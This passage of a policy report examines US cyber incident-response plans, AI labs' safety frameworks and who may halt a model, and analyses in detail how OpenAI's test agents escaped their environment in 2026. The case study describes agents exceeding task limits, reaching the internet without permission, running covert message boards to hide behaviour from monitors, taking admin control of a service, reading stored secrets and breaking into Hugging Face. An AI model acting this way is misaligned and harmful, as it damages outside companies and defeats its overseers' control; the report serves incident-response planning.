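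Three days is quick, and it must have helped that nobody had to argue about which agency did what. The scheme had not helped in the months before, when the spies were inside federal networks and no agency had noticed. In early January the group said that Russia was probably responsible and that the spies had gone on to exploit their access at fewer than ten federal agencies. The White House stood the group down in April 2021. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, later reported that a central forum had improved coordination but that agencies had shared information slowly. It also found that some had kept too few logs for investigators to use, a problem that would hinder an investigation just as much after an AI agent's escape.

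### What is left in late 2026

No public order appears to have revoked PPD-41, so its division of labour probably still applies. The plan built on it is ten years old. CISA released a draft replacement, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), and took comments until 14 February 2025, but does not seem to have issued a final version.

The institutions named in these documents have lost staff and stability. CSC 2.0 (2025), a project that tracks the reforms proposed by a congressional commission on cyber defence, found that nearly a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations had lost that status, the first substantial reversal it had recorded. CISA is rebuilding after staffing cuts and has begun a year-long review of its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November it told its staff what senior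 officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). Later that month the Pentagon's chief information officer replaced the White House's national cyber director, while CISA still had no permanent head (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), a cybersecurity specialist's testimony to two House subcommittees, asked Congress to "shore up our institutions". A laboratory could still find the right agency to call from a ten-year-old document, but it is less clear whether the person who answered would know the job.

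The government has also lost its means of learning from major incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and private experts, began work in 2022 and had no power to compel evidence. Its founding order told it to start with the SolarWinds intrusion, but it studied a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, instead. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the department's stated reason, a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The department removed the members of its AI Safety and Security Board in the same round of dismissals, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Four Democratic senators asked for the review board's return that May, according to a statement from the Office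 of Senator Warner (2025) and a report by MeriTalk, but the department does not appear to have revived it. Unless somebody else takes over the work, the public account of a serious AI incident will come mainly from the laboratory that caused it.

### Adapting the plans to AI

CISA began adapting its methods to AI before the cuts. In June 2024 its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which it plans with private companies, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through an attack on a system that used AI. CISA listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia among the participants, along with the FBI, the NSA and the Department of Defense. It also mentioned "other leading technology firms" but did not name Google or Anthropic.

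CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, but an official told Axios that it explored "threats we are seeing now" and how government and industry could share information about them (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). This suggests that participants practiced communication more than command. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

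CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025, mainly as a guide to sharing information. A company that discovers an attack or a flaw fills in a checklist covering what happened, which AI systems are affected and what it has done so far, and marks how widely CISA may share the details. CISA checks the report, compares it with what it already knows and warns others who may be at risk. It can also bring the JCDC's members together to coordinate, but the company carries out the containment itself.

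The playbook is voluntary, so a company can decline to report, and CISA cannot use it to make a laboratory withdraw a model or a cloud provider suspend an account. The Conficker volunteers had no official channel for warning the government. The playbook would have helped them with that, but not with registries that refused to act.

NIST revised its general guide to incident response in the same year. The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. The third revision, *SP 800-61r3* (April 2025), instead spreads incident response over the six functions of NIST's broader cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation carries out the first three all the time. For a laboratory, "govern" would include deciding in advance who may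 stop a model. The guide is voluntary for private companies and does not specify who should have that authority.

The most detailed attempt to apply it to AI is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include several leading AI developers. The framework turns each function into tasks. Under "govern", for example, a company decides who may put new model weights into service, and under "identify" it keeps an inventory of its models and datasets. For the response itself, the framework returns to phases close to NIST's old ones, probably because people in a crisis need to know what to do next.

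The framework also goes further than the government's documents in assigning decision rights. Its example table makes the incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while the AI engineers carry out both steps. The lawyers are accountable for statements to the outside world, which the communications staff make. This is close to what a laboratory needs, and the framework lists clearer authority to disable a model among its lessons. However, the table also lists the company's lawyers as people to consult before a model goes offline. Unless the company says otherwise beforehand, an engineer may spend the first hour of a night-time emergency trying to reach a lawyer. The framework tells companies to adapt the table, and this is the first entry to change.

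### How well the plans fit

All these plans grew out of responses to ordinary cyberattacks, and they tend to assume an outside attacker, a patchable flaw, and a clean state the victim can return to.

The first assumption fails when the laboratory's own agent misbehaves and causes the incident. The Coalition's summary lists data poisoning, model theft and harmful outputs among its incident types, but has no separate entry for an agent that breaks its limits without an attacker's help. PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident is broader and would cover an agent that broke into a server, since it does not require a human culprit. Its division of labour would still suit such a case poorly. The FBI's search for an attacker would lead to the laboratory whose engineers CISA needed to contain the agent. Both the laboratory and the company it had harmed could claim to be the "affected entity" to which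 the government defers. However, if the agent still runs on the laboratory's machines, somebody there can switch it off, an option the Conficker volunteers lacked.

The second assumption holds only in part. An agent that escapes from a test has usually found an ordinary security hole, which engineers can close, but they cannot patch the tendency that led the agent to look for one. Changing that tendency may require more training, which takes longer than a patch and may not work. Engineers will also have difficulty showing that the training worked, whereas they could test whether a Windows patch blocked Conficker.

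The third assumption is the most misleading. The Coalition's framework recommends returning to an earlier model as one way to contain an incident, much as a company restores its files from a backup after a break-in. The company can choose a backup made before the break-in, but a model's unwanted behaviour may have developed gradually over months of training, and the earlier version may have it too. Before relying on this step, a laboratory would have to test the older model for the same behaviour, preferably before any emergency. The outside company is better off because it can rebuild its servers and change its passwords in the usual way.

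Theft of model weights fits the plans better at first. There is a thief, possibly an employee or a foreign intelligence service, and the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies would each have a recognisable job. The laboratory can close the hole the thief used and rebuild its network from clean copies, but somebody else would still have the model.

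## What the laboratories' published plans say about who decides

Federal plans leave containment largely to the company that runs the system, so in most AI emergencies a laboratory would make the first decisions. The leading laboratories publish long documents about severe risks, which explain in some detail how a company decides whether to release a model but contain much less about who may stop one outside working hours.

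OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own safety policy and a separate document on legal compliance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, and in August 2026 the company was preparing a new version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and reached version 3.4 in July, while its Frontier Compliance Framework covers the California law. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish, so a promise in that framework carries more legal weight than one in a voluntary policy. This may also give a company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague.

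### Thresholds and triggers

These documents mostly cover capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards before it takes a planned step. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. Staff test the model, advisers review the results and executives decide.

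A laboratory can assess a model's capabilities quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes evaluations of its forthcoming model Astra "over the past few days". The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. But it was relying on its own evaluations, and the situation was not getting worse while the experts discussed it.

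An emergency trigger is an event that requires somebody to act at once, such as model weights leaving the network or an agent logging in to another company's server. Nobody chooses when it happens, and the evidence is incomplete when the decision is due. A threshold cannot replace an emergency trigger, because a model can stay below every threshold and still cause an incident, and staff would then need to know who could switch it off. In its survey of company policies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that xAI (now SpaceXAI) set its threshold for loss of control as a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of honesty, so a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

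*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies as of December 2025. It identifies nine common elements, including thresholds, security for model weights, the timing of tests and conditions for halting work. None is a procedure for responding to an incident. Some policies may still contain one, since METR listed only what the policies share, but it would probably have included such a procedure if most companies had published one.

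The table shows how METR's comparison applies to four of the companies.

| Company | What its thresholds measure | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Yes | Yes |
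| Microsoft | Four grades of capability, from low to critical | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Scores on quantitative tests for malicious use and loss of control | Yes | None listed |

The plans' conditions for halting are real commitments. Meta, for example, promises to stop development if a model reaches the company's critical risk threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated. But the promise takes effect only after someone has assessed the model, and an assessment is hard to finish while an agent is inside someone else's network.

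### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

The next table compares Anthropic's voluntary policy with OpenAI's Governance Framework on the points that matter most in an emergency.

| Question | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated for incidents; for deployment, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework |
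| Who may halt training or deployment | The same two decide on development and deployment plans; emergency power not stated | Not stated; "response teams" contain incidents |
| Who stands in during an absence | Not stated | Not stated |
| Severity levels for incidents | Not stated | Staff determine severity under an unpublished plan; levels not stated |
| Duty to notify government of incidents | Not stated | Reports where the law requires it and considers other outreach |
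| Incident exercises | Not stated | Not stated |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered if they could pose significantly greater risks than models already analysed | Covered "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight |

Anthropic gives the clearer account of who decides. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, is responsible for carrying out the policy, including approving relevant development and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive make the final judgement on each Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of its models, and on any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

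The policy's deadlines suit that kind of decision. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Thirty days is reasonable for writing a careful document, but an agent could do a great deal in that time.

Anthropic has gone further on detection. It plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. Such a system could raise the alarm within minutes, but the policy does not specify who must respond, or who takes over if the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot be reached.

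Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, came closer to incident planning. It committed the company to "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios", a commitment that version 3.4 does not include. Anthropic may still have the procedures. In December 2025 it announced a compliance framework that it said covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. It also explains that it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on its most central measures. The gaps in Anthropic's column therefore partly reflect how it divides its plans between documents.

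The policy on pausing has also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has promised to delay only in certain circumstances that depend on competitors, although it would "strongly consider" pausing in others. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

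People can reasonably disagree about that argument when a pause would last months, but it has little force in an emergency. A laboratory does not lose its place in the industry by stopping its test runs for six hours to find out where an agent has been. Anthropic could therefore keep its position on long pauses and still give its security staff an unconditional right to order short ones.

In an April clarification, Anthropic (2026) states that it may pause development in any circumstances it considers appropriate. The company's leaders can use this freedom. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026). But an engineer on the night shift needs to know whether they can also call a pause.

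OpenAI's main adviser on such decisions is the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. It assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This arrangement is sensible for a release, when the committee has time to read the evidence. In an emergency, management would have to either wait for advice or act without it.

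The Governance Framework does describe a response to emergencies, though OpenAI has not published its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. First, somebody notices a possible incident, perhaps through automated monitoring, an employee's warning, a user's complaint or a call from a regulator or journalist. Staff then decide whether it counts as an incident, determine its severity and notify the relevant internal teams. Response teams investigate its cause and extent and contain it if necessary. The company determines whether it must report the incident to the authorities, and later makes longer-term repairs.

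This is recognisably an incident response plan, and it offers more than the voluntary policies do. But the framework does not name anyone who may order a training run to stop, although it lists the Safety Advisory Group, five senior officers and "executive leadership" as able to propose changes to the document. Its grades for incidents are also private, even though it publishes three tiers for grading how dangerous a model's capabilities are.

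OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. An agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company's server would seem to fall under both plans. The framework does not specify which plan or team would take precedence, so each team could assume that the other had called the victim.

OpenAI can halt training. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It paused the run to strengthen safeguards, which is a different decision from stopping an agent while it is active.

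Covering internal models matters because a laboratory's newest and least understood models are usually unreleased. OpenAI's wording would probably cover an agent that escaped from a test, since escaping means getting around oversight, but "in some cases" leaves the company considerable discretion. Anthropic's policy is more specific and covers, at a minimum, internal models that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before employees start using a new model. That review is useful, but it too is a planned decision.

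The closest thing to an emergency trigger in Anthropic's public material is a set of crisis protocols for when news breaks of an act of violence or terrorism, described in its summary of voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026). Staff check whether its model Claude produced harmful material connected with the attack, follow the news for details such as the attacker's identity, and coordinate with other companies. The trigger and first steps are clear, and Anthropic could publish something equally short for an agent that enters an outside system. It also gives employees an emergency alerting system, but describes it as being for harmful uses of its services, which is not quite the same as harmful behaviour by its own agents.

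### Are the real playbooks private?

The laboratories could reply that they have detailed playbooks and that publishing them would be reckless. The first claim is at least partly true, since OpenAI describes a plan it has not released. In 2024 Anthropic listed "response playbooks" for investigating security alerts among its planned protections.

The second part also has some merit. A thief who knew which alert causes a laboratory to lock its weights would try to avoid setting it off. Members of the Conficker group suspected that the worm's author was reading their mailing list. A published playbook may also be in an AI model's training data, or the model may be able to look it up.

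But this argument is much weaker for hiding decision rights than for hiding technical steps, telephone numbers and the conditions that set off an alarm. An attacker gains little from knowing that a laboratory's head of security may stop any run, but a cloud provider that receives an urgent request from that person at night needs to know whether the caller has the authority to make it. The US government publishes which agency leads each part of a cyber response, and the Coast Guard decides in advance who will direct the response to an oil spill. Anthropic's fake weights show that a company can disclose a protection without disclosing where it is.

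Outsiders also cannot judge a private plan, including whether it names deputies or whether anyone has looked at it since it was written. OpenAI adopted a new escalation protocol after its agents' escape, which suggests that its earlier arrangements had gaps.

A laboratory could have its plan checked without publishing it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A similar reviewer could read a confidential playbook and report publicly whether it assigns each decision to somebody, names a substitute and has been tested in an exercise in the past six months. Anthropic's current review would not do this, because it covers only the commitments in the policy, and version 3.4 has none on incident response.

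### What the laboratories rehearse

In October 2026 Axios reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories were privately preparing for the "day after" an AI catastrophe. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, says the scenarios involve a rogue AI disrupting banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies, and compares them to the Pentagon's nuclear war games. Many industry experts reportedly expect a major AI incident within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it conducts preparedness exercises.

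It is encouraging that the companies' leaders are involved, since most of the officials who overrode the Deepwater Horizon plan had never rehearsed it.

The planning reportedly focuses on the political reaction, which is worth preparing for because public anger can quickly change who is in charge. But an exercise that begins on the day after leaves out the first day's decisions. It would not show whether the person on duty can stop an agent without permission, or whether the cloud provider answers the phone. A less dramatic exercise would test this better. An organiser could tell the duty engineer at two in the morning that an agent has used a stolen password on another company's server, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the run.

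OpenAI's framework promises security tests in which specialists try to break into its systems. These tests show whether an intruder can get in, but they may not show how long the company would take to decide how to respond.

### Help from other laboratories

Laboratories could also help one another in an emergency, as BP's rivals helped BP at the Macondo well. The closest they have to this is the information-sharing arrangement run by the Frontier Model Forum.

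The Forum's members share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to gain access to a model without permission; and capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced in 2026 that it planned to extend this sharing beyond its members.

This information sharing would help most before a theft. If one laboratory noticed an unusual attempt to steal its weights, the others could look for the same signs in their own logs. A control incident fits the categories less well. If one laboratory's agent were using stolen passwords on several companies' computers, its abilities might be "of concern", but the other laboratories would need to know where it had been and which passwords to change. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing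 as continuous work aimed at learning and prevention, separate from incident response. Its presentation does not describe any arrangement for members to lend each other staff or computing power during an emergency.

The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting and warns governments not to design information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. This separation clearly benefits the companies, but it might also benefit everyone else, because an engineer who thinks a message to a rival could start a legal reporting deadline will probably ask a lawyer before sending it.

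Antitrust law causes similar hesitation because it restricts agreements between competitors. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

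Altman's position seems closer to right for emergencies. Warning a rival that an agent holds its passwords is very different from agreeing to release fewer products. The harder case is a joint decision by several laboratories to suspend similar models until they understand an incident, because that would reduce what they sell, even if only for a few days. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could settle both cases in a page or two of guidance, if they write it before a laboratory has to decide.

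## How OpenAI handled its agents' escape, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the attack. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff had seen agents exceeding the limits of their tasks. They had two more chances to act before the agents reached Hugging Face.

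Nearly everything known about those decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It times many of the agents' actions to the minute, but it is much vaguer about the people and names no one who made a decision. OpenAI had legal reasons to word the report carefully, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Still, the report contains several damaging admissions, which a company has little reason to invent.

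### Late May: a team notices

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, and many of them to work without internet access. The agents could fetch software from a shared service on OpenAI's research network. On 12 May an agent in a training run used this service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and several cases of unauthorized internet access.

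OpenAI has not identified the team or described what it did next. The team evidently did not get the information to the leaders of incident response, who still did not know about the board in July. The team did not need any authority to report a training run, though it may have lacked the authority to stop one.

OpenAI's unpublished AI Safety Incident Response Plan already provided for such reports. The Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May lists evading a developer's controls under "loss of control", one of its four categories of severe risk. But the framework addresses harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and an agent hunting for a missing file did not look like a risk of that size. Staff needed a much lower severity level. For example, OpenAI could have required anyone who saw an agent use the internet without permission to tell the duty incident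 lead the same day, and required the run to be paused until somebody could explain how it happened.

The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Models often cheat at their exercises by earning credit in ways their trainers did not intend, which researchers call "reward hacking". OpenAI writes that all current leading models do this and that it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has found. A researcher who saw the notes may well have taken them for another flaw in an exercise to fix in due course. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to report to the researcher's judgement.

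### Saturday 27 June: the run continues

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. They worked out that the agents were exchanging messages through the shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

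This is the hardest to defend of the decisions OpenAI has disclosed. Detection had worked on a Saturday, and the responders had correctly identified both the source of the alert and the message board, but escalation failed. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else made the final decision, but OpenAI has not disclosed who that was, or whether the advice went to anyone more senior.

The on-call staff's response had some justification. ExploitGym is meant to make agents behave like hackers, so an alert about hacking during the test was not surprising, and the staff had no sign that any outside company was affected. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled that month, but if there were dozens, stopping a run for each one would have been expensive.

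But the test did not call for the agents to talk to one another, and OpenAI had designed the environment to keep them apart. Stopping an internal test is also far less disruptive than stopping a product. OpenAI would have lost some computing time and perhaps a few days, and no customer would have noticed. When a false alarm would do so little harm, the default should be to stop.

The responders also missed that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service on the evening of 26 June. The agents kept that control until 5 July. A thorough search of the service on 27 June would probably have found the administrator accounts the agents had created about a day earlier.

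Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI would have started others. A severity trigger would have helped more by requiring further steps. When agents communicated without authorisation and moved into other parts of the network, staff should have had to tell a named senior person, search the service and keep the test off until that person allowed it to restart.

### 5 to 7 July: a quick repair and a quick restart

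Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked the shared service offline. While restoring it the next day, a Sunday, responders found signs that somebody had taken control of it, and at 19:50 UTC they opened a security incident. They took the service down, kept a copy of its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker the same day.

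This was a fast and competent repair. It also answers part of the question about authority, because staff on duty over a holiday weekend could evidently shut down a service that many research projects used.

However, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, even though on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The ICS handover briefing exists largely to prevent this kind of information loss. Either nobody passed on the findings of 27 June, or somebody did and the leaders failed to see why they mattered. OpenAI's phrase "not apparent to leaders" could mean either.

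OpenAI let its cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July and has not disclosed who approved the restart. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service had failed at 12:56 on 6 July, less than 12 hours after the rebuild, which was a sign that the repair was not enough. An alert on blocked attempts could have shown staff that something was still trying to get out. An agent succeeded in getting out at 00:06 on 8 July.

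Later that day, agents running on the research model set up a new message board. Engineers had closed the hole they knew about, but the agents had found another. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the first board was in use.

Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not add monitoring once it knew its agents were exploiting the service. He is right that OpenAI should have added monitoring, because the service the agents had just taken over was the obvious place to watch. Whether the failure was negligence is partly a legal question, and some of the relevant facts are still private.

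The restart was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. OpenAI could have required whoever approved it to find out why the agents had done this and what the people who handled earlier alerts had found. Asking those people would have taken a few messages and would probably have brought the board to the leaders' attention.

### 8 to 18 July: no alert

OpenAI has disclosed no alert between the restart and 19 July, and during that time the agents broke into Hugging Face. They first ran commands on its servers on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

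OpenAI did not stop the attack. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not determine why so many ended then. Meanwhile, Hugging Face was containing the intrusion from its side.

This time OpenAI appears not to have detected what was happening. The company already had a system for monitoring "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but did not run it on these tests. The agents were often candid in this reasoning. One that came across the board called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to join in.

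OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company used its investigation of this incident to improve the monitors, so the comparison overstates how good they are. A page would also not have been enough on its own, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

Senior executives at OpenAI may have decided to accept the gap in monitoring months before any alert arrived. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* summary of emails that two employees sent to the executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the newspaper, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

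Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also used a largely dormant German-language programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. It should also have asked whether the intruder was one of its own agents, because it was running large-scale tests of hacking agents, and its agents had seized control of an internal service less than two weeks earlier. A playbook could require every laboratory to search its own logs for a company's name within a day of that company reporting an attack by an unidentified AI agent.

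### Sunday 19 July: five hours and 34 minutes

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco), OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials connected with the shared service. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes later.

At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials. They also gained administrator control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research network before the responders acted at 17:37. At 17:34 an agent solved one of the challenges that the test had actually set.

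OpenAI has not said how its staff divided those hours. They connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, so they spent some of the time establishing the facts, which better decision rights would not have sped up. But they could have stopped the tests before they were sure. ExploitGym agents had taken over the same service two weeks earlier, so they were the obvious suspects. A standing rule to pause every hacking test when somebody reports unexplained administrator activity would have let responders act first and investigate afterwards.

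OpenAI was also lucky in what the agents attacked. The activity that set off the alert was aimed at OpenAI's own systems and, by the company's account, contributed nothing to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face and then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily have taken this to mean that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face itself.

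The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. Three alerts are too few to suggest a pattern, but they are a reminder that deputies and on-call staff are likely to make the first decisions.

### Ten days of containment

Once the runs began to stop, OpenAI expanded its effort into what it calls a "whole-of-company response", in which teams reported regularly to executives. It has not named an incident commander.

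| Time after the alert | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 hours 34 minutes | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 12 hours 52 minutes | Deleted an administrator account that an agent had created on 19 July |
| 1 day (20 July) | Linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, told Hugging Face, and blocked ExploitGym from running at all |
| 2 days (21 July) | Disclosed the incident publicly |
| 4 days (by 23 July) | Reported all work with that family of research models shut down; locked the weights |
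| 6 days (25 July) | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 10 days (29 July) | Found and shut down another saved version from the same family |

OpenAI handled notification well. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's shared service in its own investigation. The two companies matched their evidence that day, and OpenAI told the public the next day. Two days from first alert to public admission is quick for an incident with such obvious legal consequences. OpenAI took longer to disclose smaller discoveries, announcing on 28 July that the agents had used accounts on four other services and that it had found a few more cases in other tests.

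OpenAI took four days to lock the model's weights, longer than it took to make the announcement. It has not reported any attempt by the agents to copy the weights, so the delay did no known harm. But four days would have been far too long if somebody had been trying to steal them.

The later dates suggest that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where its models were running. It had reported that all work with the model family was shut down by 23 July, but it was still stopping related training and use on 25 July. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and the next day it shut down another saved version from the same family that had received little traffic. Without a complete list, a shutdown order can miss some copies of a model. The engineers at the Macondo well had a similar problem with out-of-date drawings.

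OpenAI was more careful about restarting than it had been after the July outage, when it resumed testing within two days. It kept ExploitGym off inside the company and did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also reviewed research projects one by one before letting them run code again.

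### The protocol OpenAI adopted

Better monitoring would have helped between 8 and 19 July, but in late May, on 27 June and in the days before the restart, people at OpenAI already had enough information to justify a pause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident, and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, released the same day, says "could have" instead, but "should have" fits the facts better.

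OpenAI's new protocol for misbehaving models, which it is adding to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, has four parts.

| Part | What it covers | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Behaviour that staff must escalate, and the response for each severity level | Late May and 27 June, when staff saw unauthorised communication between agents |
| Escalation | How a warning from a monitor or an employee reaches the people who must assess it | Late May, when a team's observation did not reach the response leaders |
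| Ownership | Which safety, security and other teams must take part | 5 July, when staff opened a security incident and the leaders missed the meaning of the messages |
| Decision rights | Who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart | 27 June and 7 July |

The example triggers include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security. They are well chosen, because none requires proof of harm and the first two would have covered what staff saw in late May. IANS similarly recommends that companies using agents define in advance when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, then isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access.

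Ownership matters because the incident did not fit OpenAI's existing categories. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue". Security staff know how to find and close a hole, but they may not know whether a model that learned during training to look for holes will keep doing so. Somebody who does know needs to take part when they discuss a restart.

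The most concrete change is a time limit. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default for such alerts, whereas on 27 June the staff needed a reason to stop the run.

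An hour from detection to pause seems about right for this kind of attack. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the July message board within a few hours of the first message, so a pause in the first hour or two would have caught a much smaller group. If the responders had known what to pause on 19 July, a page at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by type across the company, which would let responders stop a whole class of tests while they look for the one responsible.

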